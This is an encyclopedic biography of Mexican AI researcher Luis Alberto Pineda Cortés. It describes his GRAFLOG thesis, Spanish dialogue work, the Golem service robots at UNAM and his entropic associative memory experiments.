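# Luis Alberto Pineda Cortés: education, robots and AI research at UNAM

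## Education and early research, to 1998

Luis Alberto Pineda Cortés is a Mexican computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). Since 1998 he has belonged to its Institute for Research in Applied Mathematics and Systems (IIMAS), where he has twice headed the computer science department. He founded the Golem group, which builds service robots to help people with everyday tasks in homes, museums or offices, and was the founding president of the Mexican Academy of Computing (AMEXCOMP). He has held his present rank, Investigador Titular C, since January 2024, according to his UNAM staff record, *Luis Alberto Pineda Cortes*.

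His early research was in symbolic AI. In a symbolic program, the programmer writes facts and rules as explicit statements, often in formal logic, and the program derives conclusions from them. A neural network instead consists of many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts on example data until the outputs are correct. Pineda Cortés (2021), in *Racionalidad Computacional*, a book on rationality and computing, describes symbol manipulation as AI's original programme, with early successes in theorem proving and chess. He also repeats an old criticism of it, that its reasoning was not connected to the world through perception and action. Neural networks were one answer to that criticism, though in his view the answers marginalized thought itself. His doctoral thesis addressed a small, manageable case of the same problem, which was how to connect statements in logic or English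 to a drawing on a screen.

### Training and first posts

According to a biography from Tecnológico de Monterrey, Pineda took a degree in electronic engineering at Anáhuac University and then a master's in computer science at Tecnológico's Morelos campus. From 1983 to 1986 he worked at Mexico's Electric Research Institute (Instituto de Investigaciones Eléctricas), where Gerardo León Lastra and Sergio Santana taught him computer graphics and computational geometry. The three had a paper in the proceedings of a 1984 national meeting on computer-aided design in Cuernavaca.

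He was a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh's Centre for Cognitive Science from 1986 to 1989 and stayed there as an associate researcher until 1992. He then went back to the Electric Research Institute for six years before moving to UNAM. These dates come from *A light non-monotonic knowledge-base for service robots*, a talk announcement from BUAP, the public university of Puebla. Mexico's science council CONACYT, the Electric Research Institute and the Bank of Mexico paid for the doctorate, and a British award for overseas students helped fund the final year.

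The thesis, *GRAFLOG* (Pineda Cortes, 1989), applies formal semantics to computer graphics. Formal semantics is the branch of linguistics and logic that uses mathematics to work out the meaning of sentences. The degree can reasonably be called "a PhD in AI" because the thesis uses a parser for English, a store of logical facts and a simple theorem prover, though nothing in the design learns from data.

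Ewan Klein and John Lee shaped Pineda's research at Edinburgh. Klein gave him personal tutorials in linguistics and semantics, and Pineda recalls a "sometimes painful" confrontation between Klein's theoretical views and his own pragmatic idea of computing. Lee put a great deal of time into the research, commented on the thesis throughout and taught him to write in English. Both men co-wrote a 1988 journal article about GRAFLOG with Pineda. A later paper gives Pineda and Klein a joint affiliation with EdCAAD, Edinburgh's group for computer-aided architectural design.

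### GRAFLOG: a drawing as a language

The same line can stand for a wall in an architect's plan or a border on a political map. An ordinary drawing program stores the line but not its meaning, which is left to the user or built into the program's code. Pineda proposed that users state the meaning in English as they draw, and that the program keep those statements in a form it can reason with.

Earlier systems had already combined language with graphics. Richard Bolt's *Put That There* system of 1980 paired words such as "this" and "there" with pointing, and ACORD, a European research project, linked graphical symbols to a knowledge base. ACORD used graphics mainly for display. GRAFLOG borrowed ACORD's parsing methods but treated the drawing as a source of information in its own right.

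The thesis's main example is a picture of faces, rectangles and a few icons. The user types "This is Luis" and places a smiling face on the screen. The position and other parameters of the face go into a geometrical database under the name luis. The parser turns the sentence into a short logical form:

deictic(x), pres(s), translate(s, x, luis)

In the first term, x stands for whatever the user points at, and the second marks the present tense. The third connects the symbol on the screen with the word "Luis", as two signs for one person. Pineda had to add a special sense of "is" to the program's lexicon because the usual two senses, identity ("Pete is the student who plays chess") and attribution ("Luis is happy"), did not cover a link between a word and a picture.

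So far the program has a name and an image for Luis but no fact about him. Facts come from descriptions. The user points at three faces and types "These are students", and the knowledge base gains student(luis), student(john) and student(pete). Two rectangles become the subjects linguistics and programming in the same way. Then comes a rule, "If a student is in a subject then he studies that subject", which in logic reads:

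∀x,y: student(x) ∧ subject(y) ∧ in(x, y) → studies(x, y)

Suppose the user now asks who studies linguistics. The program looks for some x that makes studies(x, linguistics) true, and the rule breaks this into three conditions. The knowledge base already contains facts about who is a student and what is a subject, but not about which face lies inside which rectangle. To check that condition, the program runs a geometrical algorithm on the drawing, finds John's face inside the linguistics rectangle, and returns John.

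The user can change the answers by dragging the symbols, without any more typing. If the user puts Pete's face inside both rectangles and adds the rule that a student of both subjects is clever, the answer to "Who is clever?" is Pete. Pineda calls the drawing an expression in a graphical language in the sense that, once the user has fixed the symbols and the rules, each new arrangement expresses a different set of statements, and some arrangements express none.

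In the theory behind the example, Pineda describes drawings as an algebra, with graphical symbols as its elements and geometrical relations as its operations. He then embeds the algebra in a first-order logic with modal operators (operators for what is necessary or possible), so that knowledge from the picture and the conversation share one notation. Pineda (1988), in *A Compositional Semantics for Graphics*, had already stated the guiding principle, taken from the logician Gottlob Frege, that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they combine. He illustrated it with a geographical map. Pineda and Chater (1988), in *GRAFLOG*, presented the same system as an experimental programming language, with a cognitive psychologist as the example user.

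John's face sits inside the linguistics rectangle, so a click on it hits both symbols, and its position alone allows two correct answers to "What is this?" Pineda rejected the rule of always picking the smaller symbol, because on a house plan it would let the user point at rooms but never at the house. He preferred to use the wording of the question to help identify the symbol. "Who" refers to a living being and so selects John, while "which subject" selects linguistics. A question that uses only "what" can remain ambiguous.

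Negative answers raised a different problem, because the program treats whatever it cannot prove as false, which is known as the closed-world assumption. Under one rule in the example, a student reads a book if the book is above him. If no book is above Luis, the program answers "no" when asked whether he reads one, although the rule does not rule out his reading a book that is elsewhere. Pineda considered having the program reply "I don't know" in such cases, but feared that users would then get that reply most of the time.

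The prototype did less than the worked dialogue suggests. It accepted a limited set of pointing definitions and questions in English, and users had to enter most of the interpretive rules as expressions in Prolog, the logic programming language in which Pineda wrote the system. He analyzed the fuller English dialogue only theoretically. The prototype is therefore better evidence that logic and geometry can be combined to answer a question than that an architect could simply talk to the machine.

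### Design, and the return to Mexico

Much of the thesis concerns computer-aided design, where the drawing changes as the designer works. Pineda and Garza's later paper, *A Model for Multimodal Representation and Inference*, gives a simple example using a bathroom layout. The designer has stated that the bath must connect to the gulley, the drain that takes its water. A line on the drawing represents the connecting pipe. When the designer moves the bath, the pipe no longer reaches it.

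The program has stored a description of the pipe as a line from the midpoint of the bath's right side to the point where a construction line meets the gulley. After the bath's corners move, the program evaluates the same description to get the new pipe. Design programs of the time usually handled such constraints with numerical techniques, which this example doesn't need. Philosophers of language call the description an intension and the thing it picks out at a given moment an extension. In *A Graphical and Logical Language for a Simple Design Domain*, Pineda and Klein used this distinction to explain how a design can remain the same design while its shape changes. They also applied it to objects that nobody has drawn explicitly, such as a room defined only by the four walls around it.

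Few design problems are as simple as the bathroom example. Pineda acknowledged in the thesis that when a drawing is changed, many different repairs can satisfy the stated constraints. The program also has to choose one that a designer would find natural, and the meaning of the drawing does not fully determine that choice, so the rules must include some of the designer's skill as well.

At the Electric Research Institute, from 1992, he turned to power engineers' drawings. His IIMAS publication list, *Publicaciones*, includes work on automating standard engineering drawings for electrical substations (1995), a system for the basic design of substations (1996) and, with Santana and Sunil Vadera, a design system for transmission-line towers (1998). In the same years he worked with Gabriela Garza on reconstructing solid objects from their flat engineering views, a collaboration that also led back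 to research on language.

### References across text and pictures

GRAFLOG depends on someone pointing, but readers can connect a picture with its printed caption without this. In *A Model for Multimodal Reference Resolution*, Pineda and Garza (2000) set out to explain how a program might do the same.

They adapted two examples from the German researcher Thomas Rist. In the first, a picture shows a man, a car and a bucket, with the caption "He washed it." Any reader takes "it" to be the car, but "it" could also refer to the bucket, and a program needs the knowledge that people wash things with water and carry water in buckets to rule that out. In the second, a sentence lets the reader interpret a drawing of unlabelled dots and lines as a map. The sentence says that the city of Saarbrücken lies where a line from Paris to Frankfurt crosses the border between France and Germany.

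Their model uses a fragment of English for the text and a formal language for the geometry of the picture, with translation functions between them. In GRAFLOG the user supplies the translations by pointing and naming. A captioned picture lacks the translation between names and symbols, so the program must search for assignments of names to symbols that make the text, the geometry and the relevant background knowledge consistent. If the program is given no facts about European geography, four readings of the Saarbrücken drawing fit the sentence. If it is given that Paris is in France, Frankfurt is in Germany and Germany is east of France, it identifies the dots from left to right as Paris, Saarbrücken and Frankfurt.

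In their overview paper, Pineda and Garza demonstrate the search on a puzzle from Hyperproof, a program for teaching logic. The puzzle gives a diagram of blocks and some logical statements about blocks a, b, c and d, but the diagram identifies only c. The method uses a table with the names along one side and the blocks along the other. It assumes one statement is true and marks every assignment of names to blocks that the diagram allows. Two assignments remain after the first step. They agree on a and c but differ on b, so combining their tables leaves two marks in b's column. The method then moves on to the next statement.

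The diagram also leaves out the size of one triangle. Once the method has identified that triangle as a, logic and inspection together supply the missing size:

- Block a is either large or small.
- No small block lies below c.
- The diagram shows a below c.
- Therefore a is large.

At the end, six complete configurations remain consistent with all the information given. Like the overlaid table, the associative memory Pineda developed two decades later superimposes items in a table. In his 2021 book, he traces his thinking about computation and rationality to this period's research on diagrams.

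Unlike GRAFLOG, the 2000 model did not need a user to supply every link between word and symbol. But it needed more background knowledge, which somebody still had to write down in logic for each domain, and it reached a weaker kind of conclusion. Pineda and Garza point out that the inference about the car or the map is not logically valid, because the same marks could mean something else or nothing. They left open whether a picture could help a parser choose between two grammatical readings of a sentence. Their examples were short written texts in English. By the time the paper appeared, Pineda was already at UNAM and working on DIME, a project on dialogue in Spanish.

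## Spanish dialogue systems and the Golem robots, 1998 to 2020

UNAM's online record of Pineda's posts begins in January 2008, a decade after he joined IIMAS. At that point he was an Investigador Titular A, the lowest of the three senior research ranks. He was promoted to Titular B in May 2009 and to Titular C, the highest rank, in 2024.

Mexico's national system of researchers (SNI, now SNII) grades scientists by level. Pineda held level I until 2009 and level II from 2010 to 2018, dropped to level I from 2019 to 2021, and returned to level II in 2022. His entry in the IIMAS directory, *Luis Alberto Pineda Cortés*, also lists level II. His grade in PRIDE, UNAM's performance bonus scheme, fell from D, the top grade, to C in 2018 and returned to D in 2023, according to UNAM's *Reporte individual* (2025). Neither record includes a reason for the changes. He had continued to publish, and UNAM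 lists three of his papers from 2017 and two from 2018.

### DIME and spoken Spanish

GRAFLOG took typed English. DIME (Diálogos Inteligentes Multimodales en Español), which Pineda founded in 1998, aimed at systems that people could talk to in Spanish while using images or gestures. *The Golem Team, RoboCup@Home 2013* (Pineda, 2013) lists the early work as an analysis of how people talk while doing a task together, a Spanish grammar, a speech recognizer and software to connect the parts.

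*A Laboratory for the Construction of Service Robots*, a set of slides by Pineda from about 2012, illustrates his analysis of conversation with an example about a kitchen. The user asks the system to put the extractor on top of the stove. The system agrees, moves the extractor and asks whether the result is all right, and the user says yes. Pineda treats the exchange as a kind of bookkeeping with two accounts. The first tracks obligations. The request creates one, which the system settles by moving the extractor, and the system's question creates another, which the user settles by answering. The second account tracks what the two sides have understood and agreed, and a transaction succeeds when both accounts balance.

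Pineda argues that the user and the system work out the command and its coordinates through dialogue. A user who instead typed a command with the coordinates of the extractor would be doing that thinking alone.

Pineda wrote the grammar with Iván Meza, then an undergraduate. *Una gramática básica del español en HPSG* combines an account of Spanish auxiliary verbs with one of clitic pronouns, the short pronouns that attach to a verb, as in "dámelo" ("give it to me"). Such pronouns are very common in the orders people give a robot in Spanish. HPSG is a formal theory of grammar that describes words and phrases as bundles of features.

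The group recorded a corpus of Mexican Spanish, DIMEx100, for its speech recognizer. Pineda reports in *DIMEx100* that 100 speakers each read 50 phrases that nobody else read and 10 that everyone read, for a total of 6,000 recordings of 5,010 different phrases. The group made the recordings in a sound studio at UNAM and checked that they covered the sounds of the language and their variants in balanced proportions. Phoneticians transcribed the recordings at three levels of detail, and the group used the result to build a pronunciation dictionary and acoustic models, which link stretches of sound to speech sounds. Elia Patricia Pérez Pavón had already built a recognizer from the corpus for an undergraduate thesis in 2006.

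Phrases read aloud in a studio are very different from what a child says in a museum. By the time of the 2012 slides, the group had a children's DIMEx100 project as well as the adult one.

### From museum guide to service robot

The Golem project began in 2001 as an extension of DIME to mobile robots. In July 2002, the group showed the first robot, which could hold a simple spoken conversation and obey simple commands to move.

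The group then spent several years on dialogue management and speech recognition. In June 2007 a new version of Golem went on show at Universum, UNAM's science museum, where it guided visitors through posters about the computer science department's research. According to the Golem Group's history, it also recognized visitors' arm gestures. In December 2009 the group presented *Adivina la carta* ("Guess the card"), a game for the museum's permanent exhibition in which visitors, many of them children, guess a card that the system has chosen. The game added computer vision to the spoken dialogue. The group counts this system, "Golem in Universum", among its robots, although it doesn't involve a robot moving through a room.

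Golem-II+, which the group turned into a service robot from 2010, was built on a commercial PeopleBot base. Golem Group's *Golem-II+* lists the added equipment as a laser, cameras, microphones and arms made at IIMAS. According to Pineda's slides, each arm cost about 15,000 pesos and could carry at most 500 grams. The robot could interpret a pointing gesture during a conversation and turn to face whoever was speaking. It located the speaker by comparing when a sound reached each of three microphones set in a triangle. This gave three comparisons, more than the calculation needed, so the program could check them against one another and discard inconsistent samples.

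The group built Golem-III in 2014 and 2015 on a different commercial base, the PatrolBot. It has a torso that moves up and down, a neck, two arms with five joints each, and a face that can express basic emotions. UNAM's record also lists a 2021 patent for a robotic gripper that uses sensor feedback to correct its position and orientation. It lists the inventors as Caleb Rascón, Mauricio Reyes, Hernando Ortega "et al." The hands of Golem-II+ already had three infrared sensors to search for an object once the arm had reached roughly the right place.

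### Dialogue models and SitLog

The group describes each of the robot's tasks as a dialogue model, a graph of linked situations. A situation is a set of things the robot expects to happen, each paired with an action and the situation that follows. For example, after asking a customer whether he is over eighteen, the robot expects a yes or a no, and each answer leads to a different action and next situation. The robot remains in the same situation as long as its expectations stay the same, even if much changes in the room.

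In the slides, Pineda presents this as a middle way between an ordinary finite state machine, which holds too little information in each state, and a full description of everything the robot knows, which would hold too much.

*SitLog* (Pineda, Salinas and colleagues, 2013) introduced the programming language in which the group writes dialogue models. The language's interpreter runs in Prolog, the language of GRAFLOG, and the group has published the code. Two features keep the graphs small. First, a situation can contain a whole dialogue model, so a programmer can describe a supermarket assistant's job in three steps (take the order, find the product, deliver it) and work out each step separately. Second, the programmer can write an expectation, an action or a next situation as a function, which the interpreter evaluates during the task. The function can consult the task's history, so the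 same question can lead to a different situation the second time.

The layer below the tasks is a library of behaviours such as *move*, *see*, *grasp* and *deliver*. Each behaviour ends with a status, either "ok" or a particular kind of error. When a user gives an order that wasn't programmed in advance, the robot translates it into a list of behaviours and runs them one at a time. For "Bring me a coke", the robot acknowledges the order, gets the coke, finds the user and hands over the coke.

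IOCA, the Interaction-Oriented Cognitive Architecture, connects all this to the cameras and motors. Recognition modules turn sound or images into codes that have no meaning yet, and interpreters then give them meaning using the expectations of the current situation. For example, if the robot has just asked for confirmation, its speech recognizer switches to a small language model that covers only yes and no. Speech and a hand gesture can produce the same interpretation, so the dialogue model does not depend on which one the user chose. Other modules turn an abstract action such as "go to the kitchen" into coordinates and then into movement.

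This cycle is too slow for some tasks, such as avoiding a chair in the robot's path, so IOCA also has reactive systems that link sensors directly to motors. One handles navigation and the other turns the robot towards a sound. Both run at least ten times as fast as the main cycle.

The group argues that IOCA lets engineers replace modules without rewriting the tasks, and its team papers offer some support. In 2013 the robot recognized speech with the open-source program PocketSphinx and objects with the MOPED framework. *The Golem Team, RoboCup@Home 2016* (Pineda, Rascon and colleagues, 2016) reports that Microsoft's speech software had replaced PocketSphinx. By 2020 the neural network YOLO had replaced MOPED. SitLog and the dialogue models remained central throughout, but none of the papers measures how much of the task code had to change. The contest robots had also moved far from DIME's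 speech technology. The 2013 recognizer used English acoustic models, and the later robot spoke with an American male voice.

### What the robot knows

Golem-III's knowledge base uses non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can invalidate an earlier conclusion. Ordinary logic does not allow this, but a household robot needs it because most of the information it stores, such as the milk being in the fridge, is true only until somebody moves something.

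In *Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots*, Pineda, Hernández and colleagues (2020) use animals to explain how the knowledge base works. It is a tree of classes, and each class passes its properties down to the classes and individuals below it. In the example, birds fly and do not swim. Penguins are birds, but a programmer can state that penguins swim and do not fly. When the statements conflict, the program uses the more specific ones, so Arthur the penguin swims.

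Because the programmer can state negative facts explicitly, the program can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". It answers "yes" when asked whether birds fly and "no" when asked whether they swim. If it has no statement about whether fish swim, it answers "I don't know". Under GRAFLOG's closed-world assumption, it would have wrongly answered "no" about fish.

The knowledge base also holds preferences, which are rules with numerical weights. When two rules conflict, the program uses the one with the lower weight. One rule is that an individual lives where it works (weight 3), and another is that it lives where it was born (weight 5). Pete, an eagle, works in Mexico and was born in Argentina, so the program concludes that he lives in Mexico. It can also run such rules backwards to explain a fact. If the knowledge base already contains the fact that Pete lives in Mexico and someone asks why,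 the program answers that he works there. Another possible explanation is that he likes Mexico, but the program doesn't choose it because that rule has a weight of 6.

### The missing beer

A dialogue model can guide the robot through a task as long as one of the events the robot expects occurs. If none does, the robot first looks for a ready-made recovery procedure, such as asking a person who is blocking its path to move. It starts to reason only when there is no such procedure, because reasoning takes a lot of computation.

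Pineda and colleagues illustrate this with a supermarket. A customer asks Golem-III for a beer. Its knowledge base has a rule that only people over eighteen may have alcohol, so the robot asks about the customer's age and then goes to the drinks shelf. It finds Malz, a malt drink, but no Heineken. It reports this and goes through three steps.

The first is diagnosis, in which the program records that the beer is not on its proper shelf and looks for a cause. It assumes that the assistant who stocked the shop put the beer on another shelf, and it picks the nearest shelf the robot has not yet seen, which is the food shelf. It assigns any other missing products at random to the remaining unseen shelves.

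By the decision step, the robot may have other chores pending, such as returning misplaced products to their shelves. The program estimates the effort required for every combination of chores that includes fetching the beer. It then selects the combination that takes the most effort while staying under a fixed limit, so the robot does as much tidying along the way as the limit allows.

In the last step, planning, the program searches for a sequence of basic actions, such as moving to a shelf, taking an object, finding the customer and handing the object over. It rejects sequences that make no sense, like two moves in a row, taking something with both hands full, or delivering an object before taking it.

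The robot carries out the plan and finds no beer on the food shelf either. It repeats the three steps, since it can now rule out both shelves. This time its diagnosis is that the shop has run out, so it goes back for the Malz and offers it to the customer instead. The group performed the supermarket demonstration at the final of the 2018 German Open.

The diagnosis works because the programmers simplified the shop. A product can be out of place for only one reason, and the robot sees everything on a shelf at once. Pineda and colleagues concede that the methods are specific to the task and doubt that anyone could generalize them. They also find the robot's behaviour rather unnatural, because it listens to an order and then works for a long time without talking to anyone.

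Their alternative relies on preferences and conversation. A user named Luis has told his home robot that he prefers malz to coke and noodles to biscuits. He comes back from work after a bad day and asks for something to drink and biscuits. The robot offers malz and points out that he likes noodles better, so he switches to noodles. They are not on the food shelf. The robot tries the next shelf in its order of preference, the one for snacks, without building a diagnosis, and finds them there. It looks for Luis in the living room because one rule links a bad day to being tired and another links being tired after work to the living room.

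The robot then asks whether it should record the snack shelf as the preferred place for noodles, and he agrees. It has also detected the coke on the wrong shelf. Under its rules, either the child or the partner could have put it there, and the robot selects the child, who has the lower number.

This version divides the work between robot and user and avoids the search through possible plans. But, as with GRAFLOG, someone still had to write the rules, including the one about tired people and living rooms. The article describes both demonstrations in detail and gives no success rates, so it shows that the robot could do these tasks, but not how reliably.

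### RoboCup@Home

From late 2010 the group used the RoboCup@Home competition to test its work. The league began in 2006 and aims to develop robots that can do household chores. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (2019) repeats the league's description of itself as the largest yearly international contest for autonomous service robots. After a short setup period, teams face tests of particular skills and of how well those skills work together. In "Follow me", the robot has to keep up with a person. In "General Purpose Service Robot", it receives orders that the team has not seen beforehand. Teams also present their own research in open demonstrations.

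| Year | Contest | Golem's result |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | RoboCup, Istanbul | 15th |
| 2012 | German Open | 3rd |
| 2012 | Mexican Robotics Tournament | 1st |
| 2012 | RoboCup, Mexico | 8th |
| 2013 | RoboCup, Netherlands | Innovation Award |
| 2016 | Mexican Robotics Tournament | 2nd |
| 2016 | RoboCup, Leipzig | 6th |
| 2017 | RoboCup, Nagoya | took part |
| 2018 | German Open | 3rd |
| 2019 | German Open | 5th |

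The placings come from Pineda's slides, the Golem Group's website and *The Golem Team, RoboCup@Home 2020* (Pineda, Fuentes and colleagues, 2020). RoboCup@Home's list of winners confirms the 2013 award, given for a demonstration in which Golem-II+ worked as a waiter in a noisy room and used its microphones to locate the people calling it. The list includes only the top three teams in the world contest, and Golem was never among them.

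Placing sixth in the world is a good result for a group that built its robot's arms, torso and neck itself. It is weaker evidence for dialogue models, because the ranking depends on the whole robot, including its wheels, cameras and grip.

### Students and collaborators

UNAM's record lists the theses on whose committees Pineda sat, but not who supervised them. He is the only committee member listed for the four people below, and all four published with him, so he was probably their supervisor.

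Iván Meza wrote his 2002 undergraduate thesis on Spanish auxiliary verbs. He stayed with the group, and by 2013 he was responsible for the robot's language and dialogue manager. For his 2007 doctorate, Sergio Coria used a collection of recorded task dialogues to study how much intonation helps a program recognize what a speaker is doing with a sentence, such as asking a question or giving an order.

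Arturo Rodríguez García worked on recognizing people. In his 2012 master's thesis, he implemented the "Follow me" test with dialogue models, and his 2018 doctorate dealt with learning and identifying people in changing surroundings. By then, according to the newspaper El Universal, the robot could search for a person using a spoken description, such as the colour of a shirt. He suggested this could help find a lost child. The group's robots also learned to identify people by their clothes when they could not use the face.

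Mauricio Reyes was in charge of the robot's appearance and industrial design. His 2018 doctorate was on emotional behaviour in service robots, and he published a study with Meza and Pineda on a robot that shows anger while it works with a person. Eduardo Tello Ramos and Ricardo Fierro Villaneda wrote their 2017 master's theses on the supermarket program's diagnosis and planning modules, respectively. Other members, including Noé Hernández and Ricardo Cruz, later worked with Pineda on associative memory.

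Outside robotics, Pineda and Carlos Gershenson published a 2009 paper on why buses and trains that start at equal intervals do not stay evenly spaced. In 2017, they and Gustavo Carreón followed it with a method for regulating the intervals and how passengers get on and off.

### Papers by other people

UNAM's publication list for Pineda includes work by other people named Pineda. Six papers on automated planning, from 2013 to 2016, are by a different Luis Pineda, who wrote most of them with Shlomo Zilberstein. These papers account for 71 of the citations that the list takes from Scopus, a database of academic publications. A 2005 chemistry abstract on ligands, molecules that bind to a metal atom, is by another L. Pineda.

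An older copy of the UNAM record joins three Scopus author numbers under his name, which is a likely cause. The current version has only one number but still lists the papers. The same confusion affects automatic rankings such as Rankless, whose *Luis A. Pineda* page lists 54 papers and 413 citations. These totals are not reliable, because the page also lists Zilberstein as a co-author.

The publication list that Pineda keeps at IIMAS includes a 2009 article on hepatitis C, in which he and his colleagues used the results of a blood test to build decision trees. The article looks like another mistake, but an unfamiliar subject is not enough to rule a paper out.

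## Associative memory and a theory of computing, 2018 to 2026

From about 2018, Pineda turned from service robots to memory and the question of what computing is. The subjects are connected because his associative memory system is an example of a kind of computing that he distinguishes from running an ordinary program. His book *Racionalidad Computacional*, which the Mexican Academy of Computing published in 2021, discusses this kind of computing more generally. Since January 2024, UNAM has funded the research through a project called "Memoria asociativa y racionalidad entrópica" (associative memory and entropic rationality). According to UNAM's record, the project ends on 31 December 2026.

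### How the memory works

An associative memory finds a stored item from a partial or similar cue, whereas an ordinary computer uses the item's address, the numbered place where the item is stored. In *An Entropic Associative Memory* (2020), Pineda, Fuentes and Morales built an associative memory from a table. Rafael Morales, of the University of Guadalajara, has also worked on most of the later versions.

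Each column of the table stands for a feature, and each row for a value that the feature can take. An item has one mark in each column. For example, the item (1,2,1,3) has value 1 for the first feature, 2 for the second, 1 for the third and 3 for the fourth.

To store a second item, the program lays its marks over those already there. After it stores (1,2,1,3) and (1,3,2,3), the table looks like this:

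| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 3 | | × | | × |
| Value 2 | | × | × | |
| Value 1 | × | | × | |

The program keeps no record of which mark came from which item. The table therefore also contains (1,2,2,3) and (1,3,1,3), which nobody stored.

To recognize a cue, the program checks whether each of the cue's marks falls on a marked cell. It accepts (1,2,2,3), although that item is new, and rejects (1,1,1,3) because the second column has no mark at value 1. It rejects cues without a search, which Pineda and his colleagues consider a main advantage over Hopfield networks, a family of neural-network memories that settle on the nearest stored pattern even when the cue resembles none.

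Retrieval starts only if the table accepts the cue. In each column the program picks one of the marked values at random, favouring those close to the cue's value. Given the cue (1,2,1,3), the program may return the same item or any of the other three. Pineda and colleagues compare this to human recollection, which reconstructs an event and can get it wrong.

The entropy of the table measures how much choice the marks leave open:

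e = (1/n) Σ log₂ μᵢ

Here n is the number of columns and μᵢ is the number of marked values in column i. An empty column counts as 1, since it leaves no choice. The columns in the example have 1, 2, 2 and 1 marked values. Their logarithms are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the entropy e is 0.5. The number of items in the table is 2 to the power of e × n, which gives 2² = 4.

A table with one item has zero entropy and accepts only an exact copy of that item, so it can't recognize handwritten digits, which vary each time they are written. As the program stores more 7s, the marks spread and the table begins to accept 7s it has never received. If the marks spread too far, it also accepts other digits. Retrieval gets worse too, because each column contains so many possible values that the result differs more from the cue. Pineda calls this the entropy trade-off. In the experiments it appears as a balance between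 precision, the share of accepted items that belong to the right class, and recall, the share of items of that class that the table accepts.

### Handwriting

Because a table of this kind cannot store a picture directly, a neural network called an encoder first reduces the picture to a list of features. Another network, called a decoder, turns retrieved features back into a picture.

In *An entropic associative memory* (2021), Pineda, Fuentes and Morales tested the system on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They used 57% of the images to train the networks, 33% to fill the tables and 10% for testing, and rotated the images among these uses ten times. The encoder turned the 784 pixels of each image into 64 features, and each digit had its own table. With a single row, every table accepted every image. Precision and recall were satisfactory at 32 rows. The 2020 preprint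 gives the entropy at that size as 3.1, equivalent to eight or nine marked values in each column.

The encoder and decoder always produce some picture, even from a very poor image. When the team gave them an 8 that looked like the Greek letter gamma and a 9 that looked like an "a", they produced a 7 and a 0. The memory rejected both cues. But one wrong feature out of 64 is enough for rejection, which is a problem when part of a digit is missing. The team tested this by covering the top half of the test digits. Allowing up to three features to fail made the memory accept more of them, but a half-covered 2 could come back as a 2, a 6 or perhaps a 4.

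The quality of the retrieved pictures depends heavily on the networks. In the 2020 version, the team trained the decoder separately, and the retrieved digits resembled the cues only up to an entropy of about 2, when the tables held 1% or 2% of the available images. For the 2021 article, the team trained the networks together, and most digits stayed clear up to an entropy of about 3. The memory operations were the same in both versions.

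In *Entropic Associative Memory for Manuscript Symbols*, Morales, Hernández and colleagues (2022) extended the test to letters and digits. They used 36 tables, and the capital and lower-case forms of each letter shared one. With all the available examples stored, precision was 0.8868 and recall was 0.8361. They also adapted a 2016 memory by Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield to the same symbols, and it reached a precision of 0.7957 on its training images and 0.7813 on new ones.

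This is weak evidence that the entropic memory is better. That memory used a ten-layer encoder trained partly to tell the symbols apart, and Morales and colleagues do not mention giving Krotov and Hopfield's model the same features. The classifier they used to train the encoder reached 0.9 accuracy without any memory. They acknowledge that an associative memory is probably not the best tool for classification, and argue that the two kinds of memory are too different to compare directly.

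### Speech sounds

In the original table, a cell is either marked or empty, however many items use it. In *Weighted entropic associative memory and phonetic learning* (2022), Pineda and Morales replaced the marks with counts. Each stored item adds one to the cells it uses, and retrieval favours cells with high counts. The entropy of a column now depends on how evenly the counts are spread. If three items have value 2 and one has value 3, the column's entropy is about 0.81, compared with 1 for two plain marks.

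Pineda and Morales tried this version on the sounds of Mexican Spanish. They described each sound with 208 acoustic measurements, which a recurrent neural network reduced to 32 features. Each kind of sound had its own table. They started with DIMEx100, the group's studio recordings. The system then identified sounds in CIEMPIESS, a much larger collection of noisy, unlabelled speech from radio and television, and used them to improve both the networks and the memory. Nobody has to transcribe the new recordings, but any sound the system misidentifies also becomes training data.

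The weighted memory has several settings, such as how many features may fail and how strong a cue must be. *On the multi-objective hyperparameter optimization of the weighted entropic associative memory* (2025), which Pineda co-wrote with Rivera, Castellanos and Morales, describes an automatic search for good settings. The tuned systems consistently beat the earlier ones, with the largest gains for speech sounds.

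### Photographs and linked items

In *Entropic associative memory for real world images*, Hernández, Morales and Pineda (2024) moved from digits and letters, which are simple shapes on a plain background, to the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. This collection has 60,000 small images of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They put all ten classes into a single table with 1,024 columns and 16 rows. The table does not record classes, so a separate neural network labelled each retrieved item. The label matched the cue's class 66.97% of the time.

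That figure mainly reflects the labelling network. Hernández and colleagues used a setting that keeps retrieved items very close to the cue, and note that a table with so few rows will most likely return the cue, rounded to the nearest row. They compare the result with an earlier system that also classified compressed features and scored just under 70%. The best classifiers, which work on the full photographs, score close to 100%.

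They also fed each retrieved picture back in as the next cue. The labels changed from horse to deer and from car to truck, which the team describes as associations. By the sixth step all the pictures were noise. "Associations" may be an overstatement, because the team also reports that the retrieved pictures did not resemble other images in the collection. They were copies of the original cue with more and more noise, so the network may have mislabelled a degraded picture.

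The table used 32 kilobytes to store 12,000 photographs that take up 36 megabytes. The program cannot list the photographs or recover each one exactly, so this is not compression in the usual sense. The 32 kilobytes also exclude the decoder, which is needed to turn the table's contents into pictures. In the letters experiment, storing an average of 772 symbols gave a table a capacity of about 5 × 10⁸⁶ possible items, but nearly all of these were combinations that nobody had stored.

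The same three researchers published *Remembering CIFAR-10 images with the entropic associative memory* in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2026.

In *The missing cue problem in hetero associative memory retrieval*, Morales and Pineda (2025) stored pairs of different items, such as a handwritten digit and a letter, in a four-dimensional version of the table. A digit selects a two-dimensional table of possible letters, but the program has no letter to use as a cue within that table. Morales and Pineda tried three solutions: choosing values at random, drawing samples and testing them, and searching and testing. The method also works in the other direction, from letters to digits.

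### The mode of computing

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules, and computer scientists use it as the general model of a digital computer. In his preprint *A Distributed Extension of the Turing Machine* (2018), Pineda noted that people are very bad at carrying out algorithms that aren't simple. He concluded that brains may compute in some other way, perhaps with overlapping and partly indeterminate representations like those in his associative memory system.

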